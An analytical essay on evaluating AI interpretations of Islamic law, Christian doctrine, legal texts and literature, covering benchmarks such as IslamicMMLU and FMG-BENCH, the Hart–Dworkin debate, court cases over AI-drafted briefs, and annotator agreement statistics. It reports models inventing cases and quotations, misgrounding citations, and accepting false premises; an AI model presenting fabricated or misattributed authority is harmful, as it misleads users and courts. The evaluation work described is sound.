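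Abdelaal and colleagues argue that marking answers about Islamic law simply right or wrong is "fundamentally insufficient". A model that gives the Maliki ruling when the answer key has the Hanbali one is not wrong unless the question specified the Hanbali school. Their benchmark, IslamicMMLU, has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Quran, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on law. Many of the law questions name a school, so they have a single right answer. Another 800 name no school and offer four valid rulings, each from a different school. Abdelaal and colleagues exclude these from the accuracy score and use them to see which school a model favours.

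Gemini 3 Flash did best of the 26 models tested, with 99.3% on the Quran, 93.0% on hadith and 89.1% on law. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 94.6% on the Quran but only 72.7% on law. A common error in law was to give the ruling of a different school from the one named in the question. The high Quran scores don't show that these models quote scripture accurately, because choosing the right verse from four options is much easier than producing it.

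On the 800 open questions, a model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash came very close to this. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, but Abdelaal and colleagues report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing 26 models. These results are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, its 35.6% would give a chi-squared value (a measure of departure from an even split) of at least 48, far above Claude's 16.06. The ranking of models by bias is therefore doubtful.

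The format also limited the models to replying with a letter, so they couldn't say that the schools differ and explain what each one holds, which is usually the best answer when a question names no school. The questions come from a single encyclopaedia of the four Sunni schools, so they leave out Shia law. Still, the 800 questions can expose a problem that an ordinary answer key would hide. A Maliki who keeps receiving Hanbali rulings may adopt practices that the Maliki school doesn't endorse, even though each ruling is valid in the Hanbali school.

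### Asking models about seven schools of law

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) included Shia schools and had models write their own answers. An expert in Islamic law drew questions from 38 legal texts spanning seven schools and about 1,200 years. The test has 718 items in thirteen tasks. Some require only naming a book's author, while others require stating the conditions of a valid contract, giving the reason behind a rule or comparing jurists.

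The language model o3 compared nine models' answers with reference answers. Two experts independently marked a sample of 140, and their agreement with each other was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.73 for correctness and 0.72 for hallucination. These are some of the results when the prompt included worked examples:

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65% | 21.25% | 17.65% |
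| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63% | 19.18% | 7.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79% | 27.53% | 7.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21% | 33.75% | 60.78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72% | 59.21% | 86.27% |

Elmahjub and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with any partly correct answer that contains something invented. Confusing two real jurists therefore counts the same as making one up. Their overall hallucination figures are plain averages of the thirteen task scores, so a task with five questions has as much influence as one with 267.

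Without worked examples, GPT-5 correctly explained the reason behind a rule 82.54% of the time, but correctly listed the conditions of a contract or ruling only 44.12% of the time. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that models can discuss legal principles in general terms but invent details when a question requires the exact content of a text. A convincing explanation of a rule is therefore poor evidence that the model has stated the rule correctly.

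The false-premise test consists of 51 questions, each with an error built in. One concerns the *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. It asks for the eight conditions that the jurist Abu Hanifa required the contract to state, but he required six. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, whereas a good answer would have corrected the number first.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted only four of the 51 false premises. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40%, according to the detailed results, although the paper's abstract gives the number as six. Worked examples raised the average acceptance rate slightly, from 37.25% to 40.74%. An evaluator could easily try the same test on other scriptures, for example by asking a model why Rashi thought the woman in Isaiah 7:14 was a virgin and checking whether it rejects the false premise.

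### Flattened traditions

A model can also misrepresent a tradition by making it sound like other traditions. For example, claiming that Jews and Christians both find a promise of the Messiah in Isaiah 7:14 hides their disagreement and misreports Rashi. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, treats such *flattening* as a separate kind of failure. Other examples are giving Baptist advice to a Catholic and blurring rival views of the Eucharist into a vague consensus.

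Chao's benchmark, FMG-BENCH, has 120 scenarios in which someone asks about Christian belief or needs pastoral help. It sorts them by how sure Christians are of the answer, with a separate category for pastoral care. Each response can receive up to 100 points, but a serious failure limits the score however good the rest is.

| Category | Scenarios | Example | Failure | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
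| Primary doctrine | 25 | the Trinity | denying a belief in the historic creeds | 49 |
| Secondary doctrine | 35 | infant baptism | misrepresenting a named tradition | 74 |
| Tertiary doctrine | 25 | views of the end times | overstating certainty | 84 |
| Pastoral care | 35 | self-harm or abuse | failing to direct someone at risk of self-harm to urgent help | 49 |

Fourteen models answered under four sets of instructions, producing 8,792 scored responses. With no special instructions, they averaged 87.17. General guidance on handling questions of faith, such as citing only what the model can support, raised the average to 91.13. Also telling the models to compare Christian perspectives lowered it to 89.01. Even on secondary doctrine, where comparison should do the most to keep answers from flattening differences between traditions, it scored 90.91, against 91.35 for the general guidance.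 Invented claims about sources were the most common failure in the comparisons, with 54 cases, and an answer that surveys more traditions has more attributions to check.

Three language models served as judges, and no qualified human reviewer had yet checked their scores. As a stopgap, Chao had GPT-5.4 play five reviewers, from a Southern Baptist to an Eastern Orthodox Christian. The simulated reviewers gave lower scores than the judges in 92.3% of comparisons and flagged 177 cases of flattened disagreement that the judges had missed. They also agreed closely with one another, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the same model played all five.

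The more basic objection is that the levels themselves are Protestant. Chao acknowledges this problem, having taken them from a scheme that the Southern Baptist theologian Albert Mohler popularised in 2004. Protestants can treat ordination and the sacraments as secondary because they don't believe a person's standing before God depends on such disputes. Catholics and Orthodox Christians consider both part of what the Church is and how God saves people.

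Chao replies that the scoring rules adapt to the tradition, so an answer to a Catholic question loses marks if it presents Catholic dogma as private opinion. Chao adds that other churches have their own levels of doctrine. The Second Vatican Council spoke of a "hierarchy of truths", and Orthodox theologians distinguish dogma from permissible opinion.

The adapted rules help because they let a Catholic answer be judged by Catholic teaching. The comparison with other churches' levels works less well. Chao matches Catholic dogma to the primary level but leaves the sacramental character of ordination at the secondary level, even though Chao describes it as defined Catholic dogma. A model that misrepresents this teaching to a Catholic can therefore still earn 74 points, while one that denies the Trinity can earn no more than 49. The Council's hierarchy ranks truths by their relation to the foundation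 of the faith, but Catholics may not treat the lower ones as optional. The benchmark could remove the mismatch by letting the tradition named in the question determine the level as well as the scoring rules.

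## Judging interpretations of law

A court can settle the meaning of a legal text in a way that no critic can settle a poem's. Its decision binds the parties, and often later courts, until a higher court or the legislature changes the law. An evaluator can therefore check many legal claims against past decisions, but has to judge the rest by the arguments for them.

### The settled core and the open edge

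In 1958 the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart asked whether it also applies to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He argued that a general word has a *core* of settled cases and a *penumbra* of doubtful ones that the word alone does not decide. *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) adds skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances to the doubtful cases.

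An evaluator can mark claims about the core of a rule right or wrong. A model's claim that someone may drive a family car through the park contradicts the rule. "An electric scooter is a vehicle" is an interpretation as long as no statute or court has dealt with scooters. Once a state's highest court rules on them, the claim becomes right or wrong in that state, though it can still be arguable in others. The interpretive frame therefore has to include the jurisdiction and the date.

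The American legal theorist Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car, but few people would think the ban was aimed at a memorial. Fuller concluded that readers can't apply a word in a rule without considering what the rule is for. His example shows that unusual facts can make a core case uncertain, but it gives no reason to doubt that the ban applies to someone driving to a picnic.

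### Fit and justification

Hart believed that when a rule doesn't settle a case, judges have to choose, and so make a little new law. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he compared judges to novelists who each add a chapter to the same book and must continue the story they have been given. A judge's reading has to *fit* past decisions well enough to count as a reading of them. If several readings fit, the judge should choose the one that best *justifies* those decisions as a matter of political morality.

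Suppose courts have fined a cyclist under the park rule but allowed a wheelchair. Defining a vehicle as "anything with wheels" doesn't fit the wheelchair decision, and "anything with a motor" doesn't fit the fine. "Anything likely to injure people on foot" fits both decisions. So does "anything people ride for fun", but it is hard to see why a city would ban something because people ride it for fun, so the safety reading justifies the decisions better.

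An evaluator can check most of the first test by listing the relevant decisions and asking what the model's reading implies for each. The second test depends more on the evaluator's own values. Critics of Dworkin point out that he lets judges treat some past decisions as mistakes but does not say exactly how much fit is enough.

The dispute between Hart and Dworkin affects what a model should say about the scooter. On Hart's view, a good answer may be that the question has no settled legal answer yet. Dworkin thought that even hard cases usually have a right answer, though not one that lawyers could prove to everyone's satisfaction. On either view, the model needs to argue for its reading and admit that a court might disagree.

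### Text and purpose

*Textualist* judges look for what the words of a statute would have meant to an ordinary reader when the legislature passed it. *Purposive* judges give more weight to what the legislature was trying to achieve. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had poisoned his grandfather and claimed his inheritance under the will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the majority refused him the inheritance, partly because they thought the legislature could not have intended to reward him. The dissenting judge would have applied the statute as written.

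Here is how the two methods might apply to the park. The purposive answers depend on which purpose the interpreter attributes to the rule.

| Brought into the park | Ordinary meaning | If the purpose is safety | If the purpose is quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A family car | banned | banned | banned |
| An ambulance on a call | banned, unless another rule excuses it | allowed | allowed |
| A silent electric scooter | arguable | probably banned | probably allowed |
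| The memorial truck | arguable | allowed | allowed |

A purposive interpreter can use more kinds of evidence, such as legislative debates, and so has more latitude. An evaluator should check what evidence supports the purpose a model relies on. The evaluator can look up a committee report that the model quotes, but an unsupported claim that the city wanted quiet is itself an interpretation.

Textualism restricts the evidence judges can use, but it can still leave more than one defensible answer. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a law against destroying evidence. Five justices said it wasn't, mainly because the statute listed the phrase after "record" and "document". The other four replied that a fish is an object people can see and touch. Both sides argued from the text, so a model would have been wrong to call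 either answer obvious.

### Four faults in a legal answer

The table includes a real case to make it easier to see how legal answers go wrong. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court decided that a law against transporting stolen motor vehicles did not apply to an aeroplane, because the word "vehicle" in that law brought to mind something moving on land. The other case in the table is invented.

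| Fault | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | "*Park Board v. Hallam* held that scooters are vehicles." | look up the name and number in a case database |
| Invented quotation | "As *McBoyle* put it, 'a vehicle is whatever carries a person.'" | search the opinion for the words |
| Misgrounding | "*McBoyle* held that aircraft may land in public parks." | read what the court decided |
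| Arguable reading presented as settled | "Scooters are vehicles, so the ban applies." | look for contrary decisions, or for none at all |

The first two checks are quick and need little legal training. Checking for misgrounding takes longer because an opinion contains more than its *holding*, the point of law that the court had to decide to reach its result. It may include the losing side's argument, remarks on questions the court didn't need to answer, and a dissent. A model can quote any of these accurately but wrongly present it as the holding, much as it might present the neighbour's words in "Mending Wall" as Frost's own view.

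A model may describe a case correctly and still get the law wrong. *Roe v. Wade* recognised a federal right to abortion, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. A decision from another state may also have no authority where the question arose. Before accepting a citation, the evaluator should check whether the case has been overruled and whether it has authority in the relevant jurisdiction.

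The last fault, presenting one meaning as settled where several are legitimate, is called *ambiguity collapse*. An invented case must be removed, but the model can keep "scooters are vehicles" if it adds that no court has decided the question and gives its reasons. Whether the law is settled is a factual question, so an evaluator can check it by searching for decisions on the point.

Courts now find several of these faults in the same filing. In a 2026 patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed nonexistent quotations, nonexistent and incorrect citations, and misrepresentations of cited authority in an AI-assisted brief. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight problems in a motion, including authorities that did not support the point and others from the wrong jurisdiction. The opposing lawyers had flagged only one nonexistent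 quotation, so even readers with a strong motive to find errors may miss the less obvious ones.

### *Leiske v. Kidd*

A failed correction in a Delaware dispute over legal fees shows why misgrounding needs its own check. According to Lori Will's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, and five days later the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. His corrected brief removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

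The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that Delaware courts recognise that the people who run companies "almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve". *Perconti* is a real case about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit, but Will found no such idea in it. The lawyer nevertheless insisted in a letter that the cited authorities were real and supported his arguments.

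In *Leiske*, removing the quotation marks turned an invented quotation into misgrounding. The new version was arguably harder to catch, because a search for the quoted words could no longer expose the error. Removing the marks would have been reasonable if the sentence had been a fair paraphrase, as Lee McIntyre thought part of his misquotation in Rosenbaum's book was. Anyone who finds a false quotation in a model's output should therefore check the claim again after the correction.

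The court fined the lawyer $2,500 in November. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. The court did not penalise the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The plaintiffs had already won the underlying dispute in February, but that doesn't excuse the brief, since a correct conclusion can rest on a false account of a case.

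Brinsa also describes a New York bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority. The bill covers nonexistent decisions and materially false descriptions of real ones, but exempts good-faith interpretations of unsettled law. Evaluators need a similar distinction between misgrounding and an arguable reading.

### Scoring correctness and groundedness separately

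An answer can be right about the law but wrong about its source, as happened in *Leiske*, and a single accuracy score would hide this. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a study by Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford, therefore scored each answer on two scales. They put more than 200 questions to commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before they answer.

- *Correctness*: an answer is correct, incorrect or a refusal.
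- *Groundedness*: an answer is grounded if its main claims have valid citations, misgrounded if it cites sources that don't support them, and ungrounded if it gives no citations for them.

An answer counted as accurate only if it was both correct and grounded. Incorrect or misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations, while refusals and correct but ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. For example, if a tool correctly stated that *Roe* is no longer good law but cited *McBoyle* for it, the answer would count as a hallucination because it was misgrounded.

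The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 42%. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so its hallucination rate was low in large part because it rarely gave a full answer. The researchers tested these products in 2024, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones.

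The two scales are useful, but they combine some faults that an evaluator may want to count separately. "Hallucination" includes both a wrong answer with an accurate citation and a right answer with a false one. The scheme also has no separate mark for presenting an arguable reading as settled. Evaluators could cover that by also asking whether the answer is only as certain as the law allows.

### Asking a model for ordinary meaning

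Some judges have begun to use models as evidence of what words mean. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a child was injured on an in-ground trampoline installed by a contractor whose insurance covered "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots what the word ordinarily means and whether installing the trampoline counted. He described this in a separate opinion, and the court decided the case on other grounds.

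Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, quote Judge Newsom's argument that models train on everything from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads, and so can predict how ordinary people ordinarily use words. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), he considered whether a robber who points a gun at someone has "physically restrained" them, and put a question about the phrase to three models ten times each. The replies varied in wording, but he thought they shared a "common core" that might reveal the ordinary meaning. By then he was recommending models only as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools.

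In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) proposes extending the method by generating many replies and sorting them into categories. This could reveal senses of a word that a judge had overlooked. But thirty replies from three models are less independent than thirty people's answers to a survey, because replies from one model share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes.

*Generative Interpretation* (2023), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, made the fullest early case for using language models to interpret contracts. It cites research on *false consensus bias*, the tendency to overestimate how many people share one's own reading. Judges have this bias too, so it is risky for them to rely on their own sense of what a contract means. In one of the paper's examples, a fertiliser company had burglary insurance that required visible marks of forced entry.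 The insurer refused to pay because the burglars had left tyre tracks but no tool marks. A survey could show how customers understood such a policy, but a model is cheaper and quicker. Arbel and Hoffman also argue that imperfect models are acceptable if they are harder to misuse than the alternatives.

Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, think this misunderstands how chatbots work. A model that defines "landscaping" is more likely to be imitating dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions of language than surveying how people use the word in its training data. They also showed that small changes to the wording of Newsom's two questions could reverse the answer.

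Jonathan Choi tested this sensitivity on a larger scale. He took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. The answers varied considerably with the phrasing, the model and the method of processing the output. But some paraphrases changed the wording quite a lot, so part of the variation could reflect real differences in the question.

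In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein distinguish two problems. Models may give inconsistent answers, and even consistent answers may not measure what ordinary people understand. For example, a model that always answered "covered" would be consistent, but its answers would be useless as evidence of what people understand.

### 138 insurance disputes

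Purushothama and colleagues tested for both problems using 138 short disputes based on real insurance policies. An earlier study had collected judgments on these disputes from 1,338 native English speakers in the United States (a later passage gives 1,346). In one dispute, Steve has insurance for his car and its "accessories", and a minor accident damages his GPS. Participants could answer that the policy covered the loss, that it didn't, or that they couldn't decide. Each dispute received about 30 judgments. Participants often disagreed, which may be *human label variation*, meaning that more than one answer is defensible. The researchers therefore compared the models with the proportion of participants who answered "covered".

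The fifteen models were:

- eight versions of Llama 3, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions;
- OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 7B, also with and without that training;
- the instruction-trained Ministral 8B;
- GPT-2 medium and GPT-4.

The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond predicting text, because Newsom's argument relies on how much text models are trained on. They took a model's judgment to be whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable as the first word of its reply.

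When asked the simplest question, six of the fifteen models each gave the same answer in at least 127 of the 138 disputes, and three of them did so in all 138. The researchers compare these models to stopped clocks. Most participants thought the loss was covered in 84 disputes and not covered in the other 54.

They then worded each question in nine ways that should not affect the judgment. The table shows how often a model's answer to each wording differed from its majority answer on the same dispute. The percentages are calculated from the published counts, with 2,070 answers per wording.

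| Wording | Against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. not covered, B. covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A. covered, B. not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

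Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. About 32% of answers went against the model's own majority, compared with about 36% expected from coin tosses. But the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4 went against its majority about 18% of the time, and in 125 of the 138 disputes at least seven of its nine answers agreed.

Some of the wordings are also awkward. Many people would stumble over "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", and a model that mishandles the double negative has not necessarily changed its reading of the policy. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that answers were still unanimous in only 33% of cases after they excluded the four most troublesome wordings. A judge would probably not use the strangest wordings, but a lawyer could try several and show the court only the one that produced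 an answer favorable to their client.

The researchers used *R*² to compare the models with people. It measures the share of the variation in human answers that a model's probabilities account for, so a perfect match would be 1. GPT-4 reached 0.60 with the simplest wording, the instruction-trained Llama 70B reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27 with any wording. When the researchers used the human answers to choose the best cut-off for GPT-4's probabilities, it predicted the majority's judgment in 83% of disputes. Always predicting "covered" would have been right in 61%.

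GPT-4's mistakes could be large. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, and the bath cracks and leaks into the floor. Her insurance covers "Escape of Water", defined as a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people agreed. The question in the prompt was how people would understand "internal source", which a bath plainly is, so the model may have missed the more basic problem that paint isn't water.

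Eric Martínez found a similar rate of agreement using different materials in *Traditional and Computational Canons*. GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of questions from decided cases, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez finds this encouraging because courts don't match public opinion any more often. Purushothama and colleagues reply that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Both points seem fair. The comparison with courts matters if the only question is what laypeople think, but judges also have to apply legal rules, such as reading an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer.

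### Newer models and simulated surveys

All fifteen models are now old. In a 2026 follow-up, Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. With reasoning mode on, GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes in wording, but its judgments still didn't match people's well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise report that the best commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones but can still give implausible answers. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these results don't show how models from late 2026 would perform. They do suggest that sensitivity to wording and poor agreement with people are separate problems, since a model can improve on the first without solving the second.

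Another approach is to simulate a survey. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in a 2020 study of what counts as a "vehicle", Hart's example. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones (*p* = 0.915), but the survey had been public for years and the model may have learned its results. A better test would use a word that nobody has surveyed and collect the human answers after the simulated ones.

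Simulated respondents may also agree with one another too much. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were often within the human range, but their answers varied less than people's and appeared to favour governments and corporations more. On a question about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. An average from such a model could look reasonable without showing how divided the public is, and that division may be the most important fact about a word whose meaning is arguable.

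### Predicting missing contract terms

Grimmelmann and colleagues objected that no experiment could show whether a model's legal interpretation is correct, because nobody has access to a ground truth for legal meaning. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, answered by creating one. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term from the rest of the contract.

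Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and the models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. When the researchers changed other terms to favour one side, the models' predictions moved in the same direction, so the models were using the contract and not only what they had learned about similar deals.

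Still, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Even on unusual terms, they beat every human group. But a party who had bargained for an unusual term would have good reason to object if a court relied on the models' prediction.

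The experiment's results also may not apply to real gaps, because every hidden term was one the parties had thought of and agreed on. A real gap may exist because the parties never considered the problem or couldn't agree on it, which leaves no agreed term to recover. Arbel and Hoffman accept that deliberate disagreement is different, but think many other gaps are as predictable as the terms they hid. That is plausible for routine matters such as delivery dates, but less so for events neither side foresaw.

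They recommend that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that the other side can contest, and suggest that contracts include a "Choice of Model" clause naming the model to be used, so that neither side can pick one that favours it. The clause should probably specify the wording of the question too, since GPT-4 sometimes reversed its judgment on the same insurance policy when only the question changed.

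## Collecting human judgments and reading their disagreements

Many of the checks described so far require a person to judge, for example, whether a passage supports a reading or whether a court held what a model attributes to it. Two careful people may disagree because one of them made a mistake, the instructions were badly written or the text supports both answers. An evaluator has to find out which before using their judgments.

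### Who should judge

The choice of judges determines what their votes measure.

| Judges | What their votes measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lay readers | how people without special training understand the words | Does "landscaping" include installing a trampoline? |
| Experts | whether a reading stands up to the evidence and the scholarship | Is the disease reading of "The Sick Rose" well supported? |
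| Members of a tradition | whether a community recognises a reading as its own | Would Jewish readers accept this account of Isaiah 7:14? |
| The author | whether a reading matches what the author had in mind | Does a summary find the theme of an unpublished story? |

An evaluator can compare a model with an expert, a defined group or the whole spread of opinion. Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, warns that these targets are not interchangeable. Insurance customers might think that "landscaping" covers a trampoline, while lawyers expect a court to say that it doesn't. Both groups could be right, because the customers are reporting ordinary usage and the lawyers are predicting a ruling.

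Belonging to a tradition is also different from being an expert on it. A lifelong Catholic may never have read Aquinas, while a historian who isn't Catholic may know Aquinas's rules of exegesis well. The historian is the better judge of whether an answer follows those rules, but only Catholics can show whether Catholics today would accept it. These are separate questions, so averaging the two groups' votes doesn't answer either.

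### Asking about one claim at a time

Judges who give one verdict on a whole answer tend to let small errors through. Most collections of human faithfulness labels for summaries have a single label per summary, and usually one unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether people follow that rule by having five language models judge every sentence in four such collections, then combining the sentence scores in two ways. Taking the minimum applies the strict rule, so a summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0, while taking the mean gives it 0.67.

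For all five models, the human labels correlated better with the mean in two of the collections. In the other two, this was true for three of the five models. An annotator also checked some summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. The annotator found that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people judge by overall impression, passing a summary if most of it is right. But the correlations would look much the same if people applied the strict rule and sometimes overlooked an error, because they are more likely to notice at least one of three errors than a lone error. Either way, someone who gives a single verdict on a long essay about "The Sick Rose" could easily approve it with the invented letter still in it. Judges should label each claim, and the evaluator can then work out the essay's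 verdict from the labels.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose that two raters each accept or reject the same 100 claims.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 claims, so their raw agreement is 85%. That sounds good, but two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the raters would agree if each kept the same totals but assigned the votes at random. Both would accept a claim with probability 0.88 × 0.87, and both would reject it with probability 0.12 × 0.13:

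*P*ₑ = (0.88 × 0.87) + (0.12 × 0.13) = 0.78

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that the raters could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

Here *P*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.85. (The final figure uses the unrounded value of *P*ₑ, 0.7812.) Kappa is low because the raters seldom agreed on which claims to reject. At least one rater rejected 20 of the claims, but both rejected only five of those. This is a real weakness, because an evaluator who wants to catch fabrications cares most about the rejected claims.

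Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the raters had both accepted 43 claims and both rejected 42, with the same 15 splits, their raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70. The same effect appears in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026). Nakamura, Tan and Yean independently coded texts from 14 political science studies and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for more than two raters. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues and 88% on whether it concerned fiscal policy. Yet alpha was only 0.37 for commercial issues, which few of the texts mentioned, and 0.73 for fiscal policy.

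Neither number shows whether a disagreement is legitimate. Kappa would be 0.31 whether the 15 splits in the table were all claims that one rater misread or all readings that critics have disputed for decades. Agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right either, since all of them can miss the same error, as the STORYSUMM annotators did.

### Finding the reason for a disagreement

A study of Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* shows how much a single coefficient can hide. Three research assistants read the novella and marked up to three of eight emotions in each of 1,677 short passages. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which most guidelines would call unusable. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, looked at the individual labels and found three patterns behind these figures:

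- Certain pairs of emotions kept appearing as alternatives, perhaps because a passage expressed both.
- The annotators differed in which emotions they were willing to assign together.
- One annotator named an emotion for only 184 passages, while the others did so for 1,593 and 1,369.

The missing labels are the easiest to misread. The annotators had a separate option for "no emotion", so a blank meant only that someone had not answered. An evaluator who counted blanks as votes would mistake them for disagreement. A scoring sheet for interpretations should therefore have separate boxes for "no", "I can't tell" and "not yet judged".

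Öhman and colleagues call these patterns signatures rather than causes, because the labels alone don't show why annotators chose them. Finding the causes requires asking the annotators. Gius and Jacke (2017) did this in *The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation*, for a project in which several people analysed the narration of short stories. The team went back to the passages its members had annotated differently and found four kinds of reason for the disagreements. This report adds the examples from Blake below.

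| Reason | Example from "The Sick Rose" | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | A rater thinks that the "dark secret love" is the rose's. | Reread the line. |
| Poorly defined category | Raters can't tell whether "The poem is a warning" counts as paraphrase or interpretation. | Rewrite the definition. |
| Dependence on an earlier analysis | Whether "thou art sick" is cruel depends on who is speaking. | Settle the earlier question, or state the assumption. |
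| Ambiguity in the text | "Found out" can mean "came upon" or "uncovered something hidden". | Keep both answers. |

Gius and Jacke accept only the last kind as legitimate disagreement and argue that a team can resolve the other three systematically. This seems right for slips and bad definitions, but dependence on an earlier analysis is harder to resolve because the earlier question may itself be open. Blake, for example, never identifies his speaker. In such cases, the evaluator should record the disagreement once, under the earlier question, instead of counting it again for each claim that depends on the answer.

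Bad definitions are common in literary annotation. Weimer, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *The (In-)Consistency of Literary Concepts*, asked students of German literature to mark passages where a narrator or character comments on the story. Agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for an extract from Robert Musil's *The Man Without Qualities* but 0.08 for one from Heinrich von Kleist's *Michael Kohlhaas*. The team first used a theorist's distinction between comments that interpret events and comments that judge them by the narrator's values. Annotators found the distinction too vague to apply, so the team replaced "judgment" with "attitude", which it considered easier to identify. Agreement on attitudes and interpretations remained poor, and Weimer and colleagues suspect that the concept of a comment covers things that don't belong together, a problem that training annotators would not fix.

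It can also be hard to tell an annotator's mistake from a fault in the material. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025) describes a passage in which sunlight turns auburn hair to gold. Annotators had to decide whether it supports the statement that the hair "became golden then the sunlight hit it". The statement puts the events in the wrong order, so Jayaweera and Dorr treat "supported" as a probable error by annotators who noticed only the similar wording. But "then" could easily be a typo for "when", in which case those annotators understood the sentence as its writer intended.

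The four reasons do not clearly cover disagreements between raters who apply different interpretive frames. Two people may disagree about "eye for eye" because one is giving its plain sense and the other its meaning in Jewish law, and neither has misread an ambiguous word. Horstmann and Jacke (2020) offer a practical remedy in *Interpretationsspielräume*. Their annotation software lets readers attach conflicting labels to the same passage and record the theory, background knowledge and degree of certainty behind each one. Their example is the strange passenger in Henrik Ibsen's play *Peer Gynt*, whom Føllesdal thought a reader could plausibly take for Lord Byron or the devil.

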